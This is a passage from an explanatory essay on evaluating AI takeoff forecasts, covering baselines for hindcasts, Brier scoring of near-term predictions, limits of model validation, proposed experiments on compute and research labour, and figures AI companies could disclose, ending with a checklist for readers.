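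A hindcast needs a baseline, and the natural choice is a plain trend, such as a straight line fitted to the logarithms of past values. If a model with thirty parameters predicts the withheld years no better than a line with two, the past data are no reason to prefer the model.

*Simple Versus Complex Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers that compared simple forecasting methods with complex ones. None showed that complexity improved accuracy on balance. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity increased errors by 27% on average.

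One objection is that Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, which leaves room for judgement about which methods qualify. Later evidence is also more mixed. In the 2018 M4 competition, forecasters predicted 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. The winning entry combined a traditional smoothing method with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than a simple benchmark. But the neural network learned from thousands of series, whereas a takeoff model has only one history to learn from, so the warning against complexity probably applies more strongly to takeoff models.

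A straight line will usually forecast well until the trend changes, and takeoff models are built to predict such a change. If a model predicted that acceleration would come later, three years of less accurate forecasts than the line's don't refute it. But the case for the acceleration then rests on theory, not on the model's record.

### Forecasts that fall due sooner

Modellers can avoid the problem of hindsight by publishing forecasts for events in the next year or two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, finds that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved for anyone to judge how reliable its methods are. It calls for institutions independent of the AI companies to examine the influential takeoff models and compare their predictions with events.

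Some suitable forecasts already exist. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In an August 2025 METR study, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave it 8%.

The usual way to grade such probabilities is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If growth does not triple in speed, the experts will score 0.04 and the superforecasters 0.006. If it does, the experts will score 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85.

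A single result would be weak evidence of whether the superforecasters or the experts had the better view. The superforecasters gave no acceleration a 92% probability and the experts gave it 80%, so if none occurs, the odds in favour of the superforecasters rise by only 15%. An acceleration would be stronger evidence, multiplying the odds in favour of the experts by 2.5. Forecasters learn most from questions on which rival models give very different probabilities.

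Testing a takeoff model early involves checking its feedback loop as well as its forecasts of AI's abilities. Most models predict that benchmark scores will rise next year, so a rise does little to distinguish between them. Their predictions differ on how quickly efficiency would grow at a company that kept its staff and compute constant while its AI improved. AI 2027 is easy to grade because it put dates on many events, but a correct date for a new product would be weak evidence of whether AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario's models assumed.

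### Why no test is final

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that no one can verify a model of a natural system, because things outside the model can affect the system and some of the inputs are never fully known. When a prediction succeeds, a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors might have cancelled out. Agreement with observations therefore gives a model partial support at most.

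AI research is open in this sense, because a trade restriction, a fall in investment or a new law could change its course without appearing in the model's equations. If progress then slowed, defenders of the model could blame the outside event and critics could blame the equations, and the data might not show who was right.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, takes the more practical view that modellers can validate a model as acceptable for a stated purpose, although they can only ever accept it provisionally as a true theory. The two positions are compatible. A model could predict chip purchases well enough for a company to use it in next year's budget, but this success would provide almost no evidence about a singularity in the 2030s.

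### Experiments on research itself

Better tests of existing data cannot supply information that the data lack. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics, and would now learn more from experiments.

They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. In the historical record, companies with more compute also had more staff and often better staff, so no one can isolate the effect of compute. Random allocation would remove that problem. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much of the progress credited to software comes from better data.

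Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes early work on the question of scale by researchers at the University of Chicago. They reviewed the literature, ran some small tests, and found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This favours the view that limited compute would hold back a software intelligence explosion, though researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for different advances.

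Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few companies can test ideas at the scale of the largest models, because doing so requires enough compute to train one. One reader of their article doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested instead studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as AI's need for large amounts of data. Studying these obstacles would help to show when automation might happen, but not how much progress would follow.

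Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well as compute. They admit this is expensive, and suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

The three answers can be used to estimate both λ and σ. Suppose a manager answers 1.2 times, 1.35 times and 1.6 times. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so the third answer implies a λ of about 0.68. The product of the first two answers is 1.62, almost the same as the third, as expected when σ is 1. If a second manager answers 1.05, 1.1 and 1.6, the product of the first two is only 1.16, which implies that labour and compute are strong complements and σ is well below 1.

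The managers' answers would be opinions about situations they have not experienced, and METR's trial with programmers shows that the measured effect of a change in working conditions can differ from what people expect. Even perfect answers would describe only a doubling of the research staff, not a thousandfold increase. Still, a survey of fifty managers would cost very little, and nobody has a reliable estimate of σ.

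### What AI companies could publish

AI companies could fill several of the largest gaps without running experiments, because the figures are in their own accounts. The table lists Cunningham and colleagues' requests and the public evidence they found. The last row also draws on Chan and colleagues.

| What companies could publish | What it would help to settle | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
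| Training compute of models since 2024, with efficiency at several scales | Growth of A, and whether better algorithms need more compute | Estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year; little data on recent models |
| Staff numbers by role and seniority | Growth of research labour | Total headcounts, which mix researchers with other staff |
| Compute for experiments, by area and over time | Its share of spending, and how far it limits research | Outside estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and some Chinese companies |
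| Compute for running AI researchers | AI's share of research effort | OpenAI's report of a 100-fold rise in six months, without the share of spending |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth of research effort, as a check on the other figures | Compute spending for several companies, but not over time |
| Randomised trials of newer AI against older AI | Research gained per point of capability | Surveys of staff, and counts of lines of code |
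| Share of technical advances that AI produces | AI's direct contribution to progress | Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of its research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March |

The price index matters because spending can grow at a different rate from the research it buys. Suppose a company's research spending triples in a year, with half going on wages and half on compute. If wages rise by 10% and compute gets 30% cheaper, research effort grows about 3.4-fold. If efficiency also triples, r is 0.89, but a modeller who ignored prices would calculate 1.

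No item in the table would determine β if all the figures kept growing steadily. To make β measurable, companies would need to publish the figures often enough to show a pause in hiring or a delay in chip deliveries. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring research returns during unsteady growth as one of their next steps.

Companies have reason to keep these numbers private because competitors could use them. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors. They say current reporting rules either do not properly cover AI use inside companies or do not specify what to measure. Officials could use confidential reports to test takeoff models, but outside researchers would still depend on estimates unless governments published industry-wide totals.

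### A checklist for readers of takeoff forecasts

- Which inputs move the date most, and is each one a measurement, a figure borrowed from another field or a guess?
- Can the method recover the right answer from simulated data as short and noisy as the real record?
- Did the modellers change all the uncertain inputs together, and did they explain which ones they expect to move together?
- What do the same data imply under a different equation, especially one in which experiments need more compute?
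- Has the model predicted anything, before it happened, that a straight trend line would have missed?
- What could happen in the next year that would make the modellers change the date, and by how much?
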